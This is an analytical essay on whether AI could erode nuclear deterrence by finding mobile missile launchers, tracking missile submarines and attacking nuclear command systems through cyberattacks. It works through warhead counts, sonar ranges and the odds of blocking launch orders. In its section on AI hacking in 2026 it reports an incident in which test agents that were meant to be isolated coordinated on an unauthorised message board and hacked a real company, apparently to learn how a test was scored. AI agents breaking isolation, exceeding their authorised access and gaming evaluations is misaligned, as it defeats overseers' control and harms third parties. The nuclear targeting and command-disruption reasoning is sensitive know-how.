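| 15 minutes | 18 km | 1,018 km² | 62 | 7 |
| 2 minutes | 9.3 km | 274 km² | 17 | 4 |
| None | 8 km | 201 km² | 13 | 3 |

Cutting the delay from 15 minutes to 2 shrinks the area by almost three-quarters, and AI could plausibly achieve this. Eliminating the last two minutes helps much less, because the attacking missile still has to fly for 12. If the missile is launched from a silo in the American Midwest, it flies for about half an hour, and the mobile launcher could be anywhere in about 1,257 square kilometres even with no processing delay.

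An attacker needs fewer warheads if a launcher has to stay on roads. In the no-delay case, the attacker has to cover 16 kilometres of road if the launcher is on a single road with no turnings, but 201 square kilometres if it can drive across open country. The United States would need three warheads per launcher for the single road and 13 for open country. For China's 132 launchers, that comes to 396 and 1,716 warheads. The larger number is nearly everything the United States has deployed, and using it on China would leave Russia untouched. Real road networks fall between these two cases. At China's average road density in Li's paper, the no-delay case takes about six warheads per launcher, but China has built many more roads since.

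Fetter and Sankaran's own estimates are higher. They put the number of warheads needed to destroy a launcher at several to a dozen if it is confined to one road, and at least several dozen if it can use other roads or drive off-road. They assume the attacking missile takes 20 to 40 minutes to arrive.

A launcher's speed matters as much as the time it has to move. It could reach only a quarter of the table's area at 20 km/h on a bad mountain road, but four times the table's area at 80 km/h on a motorway. Larger warheads would help the attacker. By the usual scaling rule, a 455-kiloton warhead covers nearly three times as much ground as a 100-kiloton one, so five could cover the 201 square kilometres. Li counted 384 warheads of this size on American submarines, enough for about 76 launchers at five each.

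AI might also predict where the launcher would go from its past patrols and the hiding places along the road. The attacker could then aim at the most likely spots and use fewer warheads. But a strike that covered 90% of the likely positions would still miss about 13 of China's 132 launchers, and crews could make their routes harder to predict by choosing turns at random.

All these figures assume that the launcher is moving. If it is parked in a wood and its crew does not know an attack is coming, one or two warheads would be enough to destroy it once a satellite has found it. Crews therefore have to choose between staying parked, which makes the launcher easier to hide, and moving, which makes it harder to hit but exposes it to radar that detects motion.

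### Changing the target in flight

The minimum area is 201 square kilometres because the missile flies to wherever it was aimed at launch. If a satellite could send it a new position during flight, the area would depend only on the time since the last update. A launcher at 40 km/h takes a little over four minutes to drive 2.875 kilometres, so a single warhead could destroy it if the warhead received its last update four minutes before impact and could steer to the new position.

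American nuclear missiles cannot do this today. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the United States has chosen not to let them receive information after launch, for fear that an enemy would block the messages or divert the warhead. The warheads also cannot manoeuvre once the missile releases them, about ten minutes after launch. Neither limit comes from physics. The United States developed manoeuvring warheads in the 1970s and deployed one on its Pershing II missile in the mid-1980s.

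In-flight target updates would improve the chance of hitting a mobile launcher more than any further cut in processing time. But they would require new or rebuilt missiles, a secure link to each missile, and satellites that could follow the launcher until the last few minutes of flight. AI could speed up the engineering, but the military would still have to manufacture the weapons, test them and load them into submarines.

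Drones could wait near the launchers instead and attack immediately. Pimpale considers this but prefers satellites, because most drones are slow and both Russia and China could shoot many of them down. Spotting even one on its way in would warn the defenders of the attack.

### Tunnels, decoys and attacks on satellites

Pimpale thinks that finding mobile launchers is technically the easiest part of a disarming strike, but concedes that the defender could make it much harder within months, using simple materials. His main example is covering a road with metal mesh, which blocks radar just as the mesh in a microwave oven's door blocks microwaves. In Ukraine, mesh tunnels already protect roads from drones.

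He then describes several rounds of this contest. Cameras can see through mesh, so the defender adds opaque cloth. The attacker builds satellites that detect exhaust gases with lasers, so the crew turns off the engine, or the defender runs other heavy trucks through the tunnel. Eventually the defender needs sealed, ventilated tunnels or electric launchers, which turn a cheap mobile missile into an expensive fixed installation.

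Mesh has a more basic weakness, because everyone can see where the tunnel is. Pimpale suggests building a few hundred miles of it on remote government roads. At Li's lethal radius, each warhead covers 5.75 kilometres of road, so an attacker could destroy every launcher in 300 miles of mesh tunnel with about 84 warheads, without tracking any launchers. The defender would need thousands of kilometres of mesh, or tunnels through rock, to make a barrage require more warheads than an attacker could spare. China already has many rock tunnels, and satellites cannot see inside them.

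Other countermeasures cost less. Crews can move in bad weather, when cameras are useless, and stay under cover whenever a radar satellite is due. This timing works well if a satellite passes every half hour, but hardly at all if coverage is continuous. Crews can also avoid using the radio, or set up hundreds of false transmitters for each real one. Jammers can drown out the radar's echoes, but they reveal their own positions, so they need decoys around them.

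Decoy launchers increase the number of warheads an attacker needs. If each real launcher travelled with four convincing decoys, a strike that needed six warheads per launcher would need 30 for each real one. The decoys would also need drivers and guards, and would have to behave like real launchers under every sensor the attacker had. Fooling software that compares radar, pictures and radio signals is harder than it was to fool a photo analyst.

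The defender can also attack the satellites. FPRI's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) reports that Russian analysts are highly alarmed by commercial radar satellites, which see through cloud and undermine Russia's traditional camouflage. It finds that they regard Western imaging satellites as legitimate targets, and that Russia has a growing incentive to use a nuclear weapon in low Earth orbit to destroy many satellites at once. Fetter and Sankaran note that a large constellation can survive losing individual satellites, and that its owner can launch replacements. That would help less against a nuclear explosion in orbit, or if Russia only needed to blind the system for an hour while its launchers scattered.

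Pimpale responds that if the United States built its tracking system secretly, perhaps by adapting communication satellites, it could strike before Russia or China put up the first tunnel. The system would be difficult to keep secret, because a radar strong enough to follow trucks has to send out pulses that the country below can detect. Even so, analysts outside government might be underestimating what the United States can already do. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* argues that American intelligence had important successes in tracking submarines and mobile missiles during and after the Cold War, and that most scholars have given it too little credit.

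### Launchers in their garrisons

An attacker could skip most of this search if the launchers were in their known garrisons, where Russia and China keep most of them in peacetime. One or two warheads might destroy several launchers parked together. Pimpale therefore considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind of disarming strike, and thinks tracking matters only if the target has been alerted.

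A surprise attack would need much less tracking, but it would still need some because a few launchers may be out at any time. If Russia kept one in ten of its 198 launchers on the road, the attacker would have to find about 20, and each would require all five steps. Russia could increase that number without building anything by ordering more crews out, though it would have to pay for the fuel, the guards and the wear on the trucks.

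Li proposed that China occasionally move a few launchers in cloudy weather and hide them in new places without their warheads. Small vehicles would deliver the warheads when needed. Moving the launchers without warheads would reduce the risk of accidents on the road, but it would also give an attacker a reason to target the warheads in storage instead.

A surprise first strike would be hard to achieve. Pimpale expects one to take months of preparation by several branches of the armed forces, and any leak would probably lead the defender to move its launchers out of their garages. In a crisis, many launchers would already have left before an attack.

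Better surveillance could make the first hours of such a crisis more dangerous. Watching the gates of known garrisons is much easier than following trucks across a continent, and AI could quickly flag signs that crews were preparing to leave. Fetter and Sankaran warn that this could create what looked like a brief opportunity to destroy the launchers before they dispersed. A president who believed that war was coming might have little time to decide whether to strike. Officers in Moscow or Beijing who understood this would have a reason to disperse their launchers sooner, and the Americans could easily take that for preparation to attack.

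## Finding missile submarines at sea

Even if the United States destroyed every missile truck in Russia and China, it would still face their missile submarines. These become hard to find once they dive, because the searcher must cover millions of square kilometres of water with sensors that usually work over a few kilometres or a few tens of kilometres.

### Why the sea hides a submarine

Because radar, radio and light fade quickly in seawater, navies search mainly by listening. But differences in temperature and pressure bend the path of sound by changing its speed, and in shallow seas sound loses energy each time it hits the bottom. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) cites measurements east of Hainan in which a small change in direction changed the loss of sound energy by 20 to 30 decibels. Twenty decibels is a hundredfold difference in the sound's power, so an underwater microphone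 might pick up a submarine clearly along one line and miss it along another.

The sea is also noisy, and the noise varies. In the deep part of the South China Sea, the noise can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. Modern submarines add very little noise because their builders isolate the machinery from the hull and design quiet propellers. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine, HMS Vanguard and Le Triomphant, collided in the Atlantic.

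A searcher can also use active sonar, which sends out a pulse of sound and picks up the echo. But a submarine can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can hear the echo, so it has time to leave. An American submarine that used active sonar in Chinese or Russian waters would also reveal its own position to the defenders.

### What AI can change in the sonar equation

Engineers use the passive sonar equation to estimate how far away a listening sonar can detect a submarine. It starts with the loudness of the submarine, subtracts the sound lost on the way and the background noise, adds the gain from the sonar's array of microphones, and subtracts the margin needed to report a detection. In symbols:

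SE = SL − TL − NL + AG − DT

All the terms are in decibels, and the sonar can detect the submarine when SE is zero or more.

| Term | Meaning | Can the searcher's AI improve it? |
|---|---|---|
| SE, signal excess | How far the signal exceeds what detection requires | Yes, through the last two terms |
| SL, source level | How loud the submarine is | No |
| TL, transmission loss | How much sound fades on the way | No, though AI can help predict it |
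| NL, noise level | How loud the sea is | No |
| AG, array gain | How much the microphones and processing suppress the noise | Yes |
| DT, detection threshold | How far the signal must stand out before someone reports a submarine | Yes, by classifying sounds better |

Suppose a submarine has a source level of 120 dB, the figure one Chinese source gives for the Type 094, China's current missile submarine. The other numbers in this example are invented: 60 dB of background noise, 25 dB of array gain and a threshold of 5 dB. The sonar can then tolerate a loss of 120 − 60 + 25 − 5 = 80 dB. If the sound spreads equally in all directions (spherical spreading), the loss is 20 log₁₀(r), where r is the distance in metres. The loss reaches 80 dB at 10,000 metres, so the sonar has a range of 10 km.

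If better software adds 6 dB of gain, the range doubles to 20 km and each sensor covers four times the area:

| Area to cover | Sensors with 10 km range | Sensors with 20 km range |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million km² of open ocean | 32,000 | 8,000 |
| 3 million km² of defended home waters | 9,500 | 2,400 |

A real network would need about a fifth more, because the circles have to overlap to leave no gaps.

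Reducing the number of sensors needed from 32,000 to 8,000 would be very valuable, but the submarine's owner can cancel the gain by making the submarine 6 dB quieter, which brings the detection range back down to 10 km. Changes in the sea can matter just as much. Stefanick reports that noise in the Barents Sea, where Russia keeps many of its missile submarines, has been rising by about 10 dB a decade as shipping increases. Under spherical spreading, a 10 dB rise in noise cuts the detection range by about two-thirds.

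Submarines can also make themselves quieter by slowing down, and a missile submarine on patrol rarely needs to move fast. A Chinese naval study estimated how far away American-type sensors could detect Chinese submarines near the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometre-wide passage between the East China Sea and the Pacific. A large array on the seabed could detect a fast submarine at 50 to 90 km and a slow one at 5 to 63 km. An array towed behind a ship could detect a fast submarine at 3 to 49 km and a slow one at 1 to 6 km.

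In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined AI, quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar improves submarine detection. He called the improvement evolutionary, not revolutionary. Stefanick finds that neural networks work best when engineers combine them with models of ocean physics, but that they still do worse as the signal gets weaker relative to the noise.

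Processing cannot recover a signal that never reached the microphones in usable form. Software can average out noise over a longer recording, but in ordinary broadband detection the recording must be about sixteen times as long to detect a signal 6 dB fainter. By then the submarine has moved and the path of the sound has changed. Longer microphone arrays also help, but the sea distorts sound differently along their length, which limits the benefit.

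False alarms are another constraint. If 8,000 sensors each decided once a minute whether they had detected a submarine, they would make about 11.5 million decisions a day. An error rate of one in 100,000 would produce about 115 false alarms a day, and someone would have to investigate each one. AI should help a good deal, because it can compare a sound with a huge library of recordings of ships, whales and known submarines. But Stefanick notes that when false alarms are too dense, tracking software can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power.

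### Wakes, lasers and magnetic fields

A moving submarine disturbs the water, and in some conditions the disturbance reaches the surface, where radar can detect it. American and Soviet scientists put great effort into this method from the 1970s. In a Chinese simulation that Stefanick cites, radar could sometimes identify a submarine's wake, but the chance fell dramatically if the submarine was slow or deep, or if the wind was strong. Missile submarines can stay both slow and deep, and Stefanick found no public evidence that radar satellites could reliably detect one in those conditions without too many false alarms.

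Radar may work better for the defender. The Yellow Sea is at most 140 metres deep, so an American submarine hunting there would have to stay fairly near the surface, and might have to move quickly to locate its target. Chinese drones with radar might then detect its wake.

Laser sounding, or lidar, sends pulses of light into the water and measures what comes back. In very clear ocean water, the colour of light that penetrates best loses about 3% of its strength per metre. A pulse that travels down 100 metres and back keeps only about 0.2% of its strength, before counting losses from scattering and the trip back to the satellite. If the water absorbed 10% per metre, less than a billionth would remain. Cloud also blocks the light, and it covers between 50% and nearly 80% of the sky over the Taiwan Strait.

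Stefanick estimates that a satellite passing over a submarine would need a laser of about two kilowatts, firing 2,000 pulses a second, to hit the submarine with three pulses. Such a laser would be powerful but not impossible. The search would still be slow, because a satellite examining a strip 100 metres wide would need to spend about 165 days over water to cover 10 million square kilometres once. Any object about ten metres across could also cause a false alarm.

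A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, even when the submarine is deep or moving slowly. Aircraft already carry magnetic detectors, but their range is only about 1,000 metres, which has to cover both the aircraft's height above the water and the submarine's depth. The distortion weakens with the cube of distance, so doubling the range requires a sensor eight times as sensitive. Some researchers claim that quantum sensors could detect a submarine at 6 km, which would require a sensor 216 times as sensitive as today's. At the current range, an aircraft flying at 300 km/h would need at least 5,000 hours to search 3 million square kilometres. Magnetic detectors are therefore much better at confirming a suspected position than at searching an ocean.

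Nuclear submarines also emit antineutrinos, particles that pass through almost anything, so a crew cannot block them. *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos* (2026) revisits the old idea of detecting submarines this way because detectors have improved greatly over the past 30 years. But almost all the particles pass through detectors too. By a rough calculation, a 1,000-tonne detector 10 km from a 100-megawatt reactor would catch about one a day. AI could distinguish these detections from the background, but it could not increase their rate.

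### Following submarines with drones

A navy that found a missile submarine, perhaps as it left port, could try to follow it for the rest of its patrol. Attack submarines can do this, but an American Virginia-class boat costs about $5 billion, according to The Economist (2026). Underwater drones would be much cheaper. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* argues that large numbers of them could eventually expose even American missile submarines.

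The main difficulty in trailing a submarine with drones is energy. Researchers at China's Dalian Naval Academy calculated that an American drone called Proteus, with an improved power source, could travel 560 km at 19 km/h (about 29 hours) or 2,780 km at 9.3 km/h (about 12 days). Following a submarine through a 60-day patrol would therefore take at least five drones in succession, and the submarine could escape by speeding up. Diesel engines would give a drone more range, but they are noisy. A small reactor would give it much more, but the reactor and the machinery to keep it quiet would make the drone cost nearly as much as an attack submarine.

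Each drone would also have to hand over tracking to the next without knowing in advance where the submarine would go. Stefanick assumes that drones could signal to each other over 10 km, which he considers generous, and spaces them 10 km apart across 10 million square kilometres of the open ocean where American submarines patrol. This would take 100,000 drones, plus others in transit or under repair. The same grid over 3 million square kilometres of Russian or Chinese home waters would take 30,000.

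Cost alone might not rule this out. If each drone cost $5 million, 30,000 would cost $150 billion, and a tenfold fall in manufacturing costs would cut that to $15 billion. But a signal loud enough to carry 10 km would probably warn the submarine's crew, and the defenders could hear it too. Quieter signals with a shorter range would require many more drones. Halving the spacing to 5 km would quadruple the number.

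Following a submarine quietly is also difficult for a drone. Passive sonar gives the direction of a noise but usually not its distance, so the drone has to manoeuvre and take several bearings to estimate the distance. This requires it to be faster or more agile than the submarine, and its own machinery makes it harder to hear anything.

In 2025 Stefanick expected software that could help drones cope with currents, reefs and fishing nets far from base to mature slowly. AI has weakened that objection, but better software does not give a drone more fuel or a quieter way to communicate.

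Attaching a beacon to a submarine in port would remove the need to search for it at sea. But the beacon would have to transmit loudly enough for a distant American receiver to detect it, and the submarine's owner could detect it too. Navies also guard their submarines in port and could use robots to inspect the hulls.

### When the United States could track Soviet submarines

The United States followed Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, reconstructs how it did so.

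Early Soviet submarine missiles had short ranges, so the submarines had to sail close to the American coast. Most came from bases in the western Soviet Union and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom to reach the Atlantic. There they came within range of the Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS), a network of microphones on the seabed.

SOSUS used an ocean layer called the deep sound channel. Sound slows as water gets colder with depth, then speeds up as the pressure rises. Since sound bends towards the slowest layer, much of it stays trapped there and can travel hundreds of miles. This let SOSUS detect submarines from very far away, but only locate them roughly. Finabel (2026), a European military research organisation, puts the uncertainty in a submarine's position at about 97 km in every direction, an area roughly the size of Belgium.

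Patrol aircraft and attack submarines then searched that area. An attack submarine could follow a Soviet boat for its whole patrol. If it lost contact, SOSUS and the aircraft could often find the boat again. American submarines followed so closely that they collided with Soviet boats at least three times in 1970. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, later recalled, "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

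*Shadowing Soviet subs during the cold war* (2015), which quotes a history of these operations, reports that the advantage depended on three conditions: Soviet submarines were noisy, their crews did not know the Americans were following them, and they patrolled in the open sea. None of these conditions lasted. A spy in the US Navy told the Soviets about American operations, and Soviet submarines became quieter.

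New missiles with much longer ranges also let Soviet submarines threaten the United States from defended Arctic waters near home, as the Submarine Force Museum's *Cold War Cat and Mouse, Part III* describes. An analysis published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1985) gave Western success in hunting submarines as one of the likely reasons for this change, which helped end the American advantage.

In 1986 the US Navy said publicly that it would enter these waters and attack the submarines there. It had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985, compared with 50 in service in 2022.

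Long and Green also say that the United States invested heavily in tracking Soviet mobile missile launchers on land, by intercepting radio signals and by other means, and that newer technology has since improved its prospects of tracking such launchers. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, adds that this work included drones and satellites that intercept signals. He admires the research but notes how often Long and Green use words such as "suggestive", "likely" and "could have" when they describe what these systems achieved.

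The evidence about submarines is stronger because it includes long periods of actual trailing. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would ever have succeeded, but their history shows that public scepticism can be wrong. In the 1950s, analysts at the RAND Corporation thought that the United States could not find Soviet air bases, while American intelligence was already mapping them, partly by interviewing more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union. The United States could likewise have a secret advantage over Chinese or Russian submarines today, though it would have to overcome the conditions that ended its last one.

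### How long submarines can stay hidden

Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least the next 20 years. To illustrate the difficulty of finding them, he imagines ten American attack submarines searching for five missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres, about the size of the likely Russian or Chinese patrol areas. Each attack submarine moves at 10 km/h and detects everything within 10 km, with no false alarms. He also assumes that the Americans know which part of the area each missile submarine is in and that nobody interferes with the search.

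If the missile submarines stayed still, the hunters could find all five in 63 days. If they moved about, each could slip into water that the Americans had already searched. The chance of finding one submarine within t days is then approximately

1 − e^(−t/63)

Stefanick calculates a 77% chance of finding all five submarines in 180 days and about a 10% chance in 60 days. If AI doubled the detection range to 20 km, the 60-day chance would rise to about 45%. That would make the search much more useful to a navy fighting a long war, but the chance of finding all five in the first week would still be less than one in a thousand.

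The United States would do better to start following the submarines as they left port, before a crisis. The defenders could respond by leading their submarines past hidden sensors and looking for anything following them, a tactic known as "delousing". Even during a random search, the defenders would also be looking for the hunter. If their sensors were three times as likely to detect the hunter in any given hour as the hunter was to detect a submarine, they would have a 75% chance of detecting it first.

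Others are more optimistic about detection. *Transparent Oceans* (2020), a study led by Roger Bradbury of the Australian National University, looked ahead to the 2050s and warned in its subtitle that countering detection "may be insuperable". This does not directly contradict Stefanick, whose 20-year timeframe ends in the mid-2040s. Simultaneous progress in several kinds of sensor could also achieve more than progress in any one of them. Winter-Levy, himself a sceptic, gave 80,000 Hours the best version of this case, which is that AI could combine faint signs from sonar, magnetic detectors, radar satellites and intercepted messages.

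Stefanick's forecast is weakest on timescale. He considers AI mainly as software for processing sonar, and says little about AI that speeds up research and manufacturing. If AI packed 20 years of progress into five, his date would be too late. His argument about the defender's advantages would still apply, unless the defender was so far behind that it could not use similar technology in time. The United States would also have to put thousands of sensors in or near hostile waters, where the defender would have a good chance of noticing them.

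### Chinese and Russian submarines in home waters

China's submarines are the easier target, partly because China has only six. Under Stefanick's assumptions, if two were at sea, ten American submarines would have a nearly 40% chance of finding both within 60 days, compared with a 10% chance of finding all five if five were at sea.

The Type 094's noise level is less clear. American naval intelligence judged in 2009 that it was easier to detect than Russia's Akula attack submarines, which were about as detectable as the American Los Angeles class. An earlier Chinese source had put the Type 094 on a par with the Los Angeles class, and later boats may be quieter. James Fanell, a retired American naval intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that the United States could not be highly certain of finding Chinese missile submarines once a crisis had begun. He wanted the navy to follow every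 one from the start of its patrol.

China is also making its nearby seas more dangerous for forces hunting its missile submarines. *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* (Graham and Singer) describes a planned network with five layers, from the seabed to space. Horowitz (2026), in testimony to a congressional commission, cautions that public information about the project is limited. Even an incomplete network could be useful near the submarine bases, where China could connect sensors to the shore by cable and train its software on years of local recordings. China could also lay remotely controlled mines and use underwater loudspeakers as decoys by playing recordings of its submarines.

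China may already be building its next missile submarine, the Type 096, according to CIMSEC, a maritime security organisation. Its noise level is unknown. If it were 12 dB quieter than the Type 094, a sonar that could detect the older submarine at 20 km would detect the new one at only 5 km, and covering the same area would take sixteen times as many sensors. The fleet may also grow. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, cited by The Economist, estimates from satellite images that China has been building about one missile submarine a year since 2024.

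Russia's newer submarines are already much quieter than its older ones. American naval intelligence expected the Borei class, Russia's latest missile submarine, to be only slightly noisier than the Severodvinsk attack submarine. In 2021 an American general described the Severodvinsk as nearly on a par with American submarines. Russia has also been developing a seabed sonar network called Harmony and a drone called Surrogat, which can imitate a submarine and has an advertised range of 1,400 km.

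Russia's missile submarines are not completely safe in the Barents Sea. Because Finland has joined NATO, some of Russia's most sensitive submarine bases are within 200 km of the alliance's territory, and American aircraft can now collect intelligence from Finnish airspace. This may help the United States notice when submarines leave port. Following them would still require attack submarines. Assigning ten to Russia and ten to China would take up 40% of America's attack submarines, and a larger share of those not under repair. In a war over Taiwan, the navy would need many of the same submarines to sink Chinese ships and protect its aircraft carriers.

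If the United States had a 95% chance of successfully following each of five Russian submarines, it would still have a 23% chance of losing track of at least one. A single Borei-class submarine carries 16 missiles, each of which can carry several nuclear warheads.

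## Cyberattack on command and warning systems

A submarine that escapes its pursuers can retaliate only if its crew receives an order to fire or already has instructions for acting without one. An attacker who could block that order would not need to find the submarine. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that hacking is the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and the hardest to assess.

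### From warning to launch order

The American warning system is the best documented. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes how, in a Russian attack, satellites would detect the heat of the rising missiles and ground radars would then track them. Officers want confirmation from two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. The Pentagon issued guidance calling for this after a training tape in 1979 and a faulty computer chip in 1980 produced false warnings of a Soviet attack.

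Officers would then bring the president, the defence secretary and senior commanders into a conference call. Missiles from another continent might give as little as 15 to 30 minutes' warning, and missiles from a nearby submarine only a few minutes. A president who decided to retaliate would choose from a set of prepared options and confirm his identity with codes on a card.

The Pentagon's command centre would turn the decision into a short encrypted message and send it by several routes at once, including radio and satellite. Aircraft trailing very long wires would also transmit it at very low frequencies, which penetrate seawater, so submarines could receive it without surfacing. If the command centres on the ground were gone, a general or admiral on one of these aircraft could direct nuclear operations, and its crew could launch the silo missiles from the air.

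All this involves more than 150 systems. Russia and China have to perform the same functions but publish much less about how they do it. American planners would depend on secret intelligence to know which Russian or Chinese systems mattered most.

An attacker could try to blind the warning sensors so that leaders learned of the strike too late. It could try to slow the decision to retaliate, perhaps by giving officers reason to doubt the sensor data. Or it could try to keep the launch order from reaching the crews. Blocking the order would help the attacker most, but the attacker would have to block every route the order could take and keep them all blocked until the victim had no weapons left to fire.

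### What a delay is worth

A cyberattack might not need to stop the order. Winter-Levy suggests that it could help by buying time for the rest of the strike.

Suppose American missiles take 30 minutes to reach Russia's silos, and Russia needs 20 minutes to detect them, decide and launch. Russia then has 10 minutes to spare. A cyberattack that delayed the launch by 11 minutes would leave Russia's missiles in their silos when the warheads landed, and would be as useful to the attacker as one that destroyed the command system.

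Delaying the order to leave would also help an attacker destroy mobile launchers kept in garages. If a launcher left 12 minutes before impact and drove across open country at 40 km/h, the attacker would need about 13 warheads to destroy it. If the order arrived nine minutes late, the launcher would be at most two kilometres from its garage at impact, and a single 100-kiloton warhead aimed at the garage would destroy it.

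China might be especially vulnerable to delay in peacetime. Because it stores most of its warheads apart from its missiles, its crews would need several orders before they had an armed missile to fire, and a few hours of confusion could hold up the whole sequence. This weakness would shrink during a crisis, once China had moved the warheads to the missiles.

An hour-long cyberattack could be decisive against a silo field but would make almost no difference to a submarine on patrol. In Stefanick's example, the ten American hunters have only about a 1.6% chance of finding any one moving missile submarine in a day. Unless the Americans were already following it, they would have to keep orders from reaching it for weeks.

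### What AI can do in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public because of its hacking ability. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help.

The British government's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded at 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, which it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview captured the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next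 best model. It was still improving when it reached the institute's limit on computing, so a government that used more computing would probably get better results.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence and distinguished finding a flaw from exploiting it. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and found the AI model Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months).

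It was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. Twenty-one large organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May. But these organisations were also searching much harder, partly because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already searched. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5, which is modestly better.

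In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing worked together to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted several days, and the agents coordinated it on a message board that nobody had authorised. Three outside researchers investigated at OpenAI's offices, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying to learn how a hacking test was scored.

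A real company's network is a better guide than a simulated one to how AI would perform against a command system. Scale also matters because attacking such a system would mean working on many different networks at once, which used to require a large number of specialists with rare skills. Hundreds of cooperating AI agents could do much of that work.

The American government is already buying this technology. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that 2026 is the first year Cyber Command, the military's hacking organisation, has dedicated funding for AI. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* adds that the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, was among the few agencies with access to Mythos Preview in April 2026.

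### Finding flaws and fixing them

The same models help defenders. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which its Claude models wrote computer-checkable mathematical proofs about 123 open-source software libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. Unlike a patch, which removes a known flaw, a proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, including those that an attacker has found and kept secret.

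However, the proofs cover only particular entry points into each library, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and a model of one type of computer, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that the program will not crash or misuse its memory under those conditions. They could not protect a launch network from a stolen password or a bribed technician.

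Defenders have also been slow to repair the flaws that AI finds. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software, had confirmed 1,094 serious flaws in open-source projects, but only 97 had been patched, according to an early count reported by The Next Web. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* attributes part of the delay to researchers usually keeping a new flaw private for about 90 days while developers work on it. But five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck still counted only 202 fixed findings across 113 software projects.

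A lead in AI could help an attacker most in this gap between finding a flaw and fixing it. If the United States found a flaw in Chinese software today and China took six months to find and repair it, American hackers would have six months to use it. But Chinese models are only months behind American ones, and China can give its models the full source code and wiring diagrams of its own command system, which American hackers might have to steal or guess.

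Open-source projects are also an imperfect guide to military repairs, because many rely on volunteers, whereas a nuclear command can order its engineers to fix a flaw overnight. But Hays describes a rigorous certification process for American nuclear command systems, meant to ensure that they work exactly as intended. If Russia and China do something similar, every software change may need lengthy checks, and officers may reasonably hesitate to alter a working launch system during a crisis.

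### Networks built for nuclear war

Nobody has published a test of AI against anything like a Russian or Chinese launch network. The AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on simulated networks that had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute also gave the model access to the network at the start, and gaining that access may be the hardest part of a real attack on a military system. The institute concluded that it could not say whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems.

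**Redundancy.** Nuclear-armed states build several routes for the same order, using different frequencies and software. Suppose the attacker has the same chance of blocking each route, and success on one has no effect on the others:

| Number of routes | Chance of blocking all, at 90% each | Chance of blocking all, at 99% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 3 | 73% | 97% |
| 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |

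If an attacker has a 90% chance of blocking each of five independent routes, there is still a 41% chance that the launch order gets through. AI could improve the attacker's odds by making each route easier to block, or by finding a component that several routes share. Disabling that component would block all of those routes at once, so ten routes might protect the order no better than one. Defenders know this and can use their own models to look for shared components.

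Backup systems protect against complete failure better than against delay. If the main network went down, officers might need several minutes to notice, agree that the fault was real and switch to a backup. Drills would shorten the delay, but a state that planned to launch on warning would have only a few minutes to act.

Command systems are also hard to destroy physically. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. AI could help the United States find mobile command posts and command aircraft, but locating a bunker more precisely would not help destroy it at that depth. Cutting the bunker's communications would be more effective, since leaders who survive underground still need cables or antennas to give orders.

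**Isolation.** A network with no connection to the internet is much harder to reach, and old analogue equipment may have no software to attack. Hays notes that this partly protects the older parts of the American system, but that the risk grows where engineers connect them to newer digital parts. Russia probably has a similar mixture of old and new equipment. China built much of its force more recently, so its command system may be more digital, although there is little public evidence on this.

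Isolation has failed before. The Stuxnet malware, which became public in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant whose control network was not connected to the internet. The agents in OpenAI's tests were also supposed to be isolated. But neither the Iranian plant nor OpenAI's testing system had the redundancy of a system designed to work during a nuclear war. An attacker may also need spies or tampered equipment to get into an isolated network, and AI models that write code faster would not provide either.

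An attacker would need to gain access before the day of the strike and keep it undetected, perhaps for years. Suppose that each month the defender has a 5% chance of discovering an intrusion or closing it by accident during routine maintenance. The attacker would then have a 54% chance of keeping its access to one network for a year, and a less than 5% chance of keeping its access to all five if it needed five.

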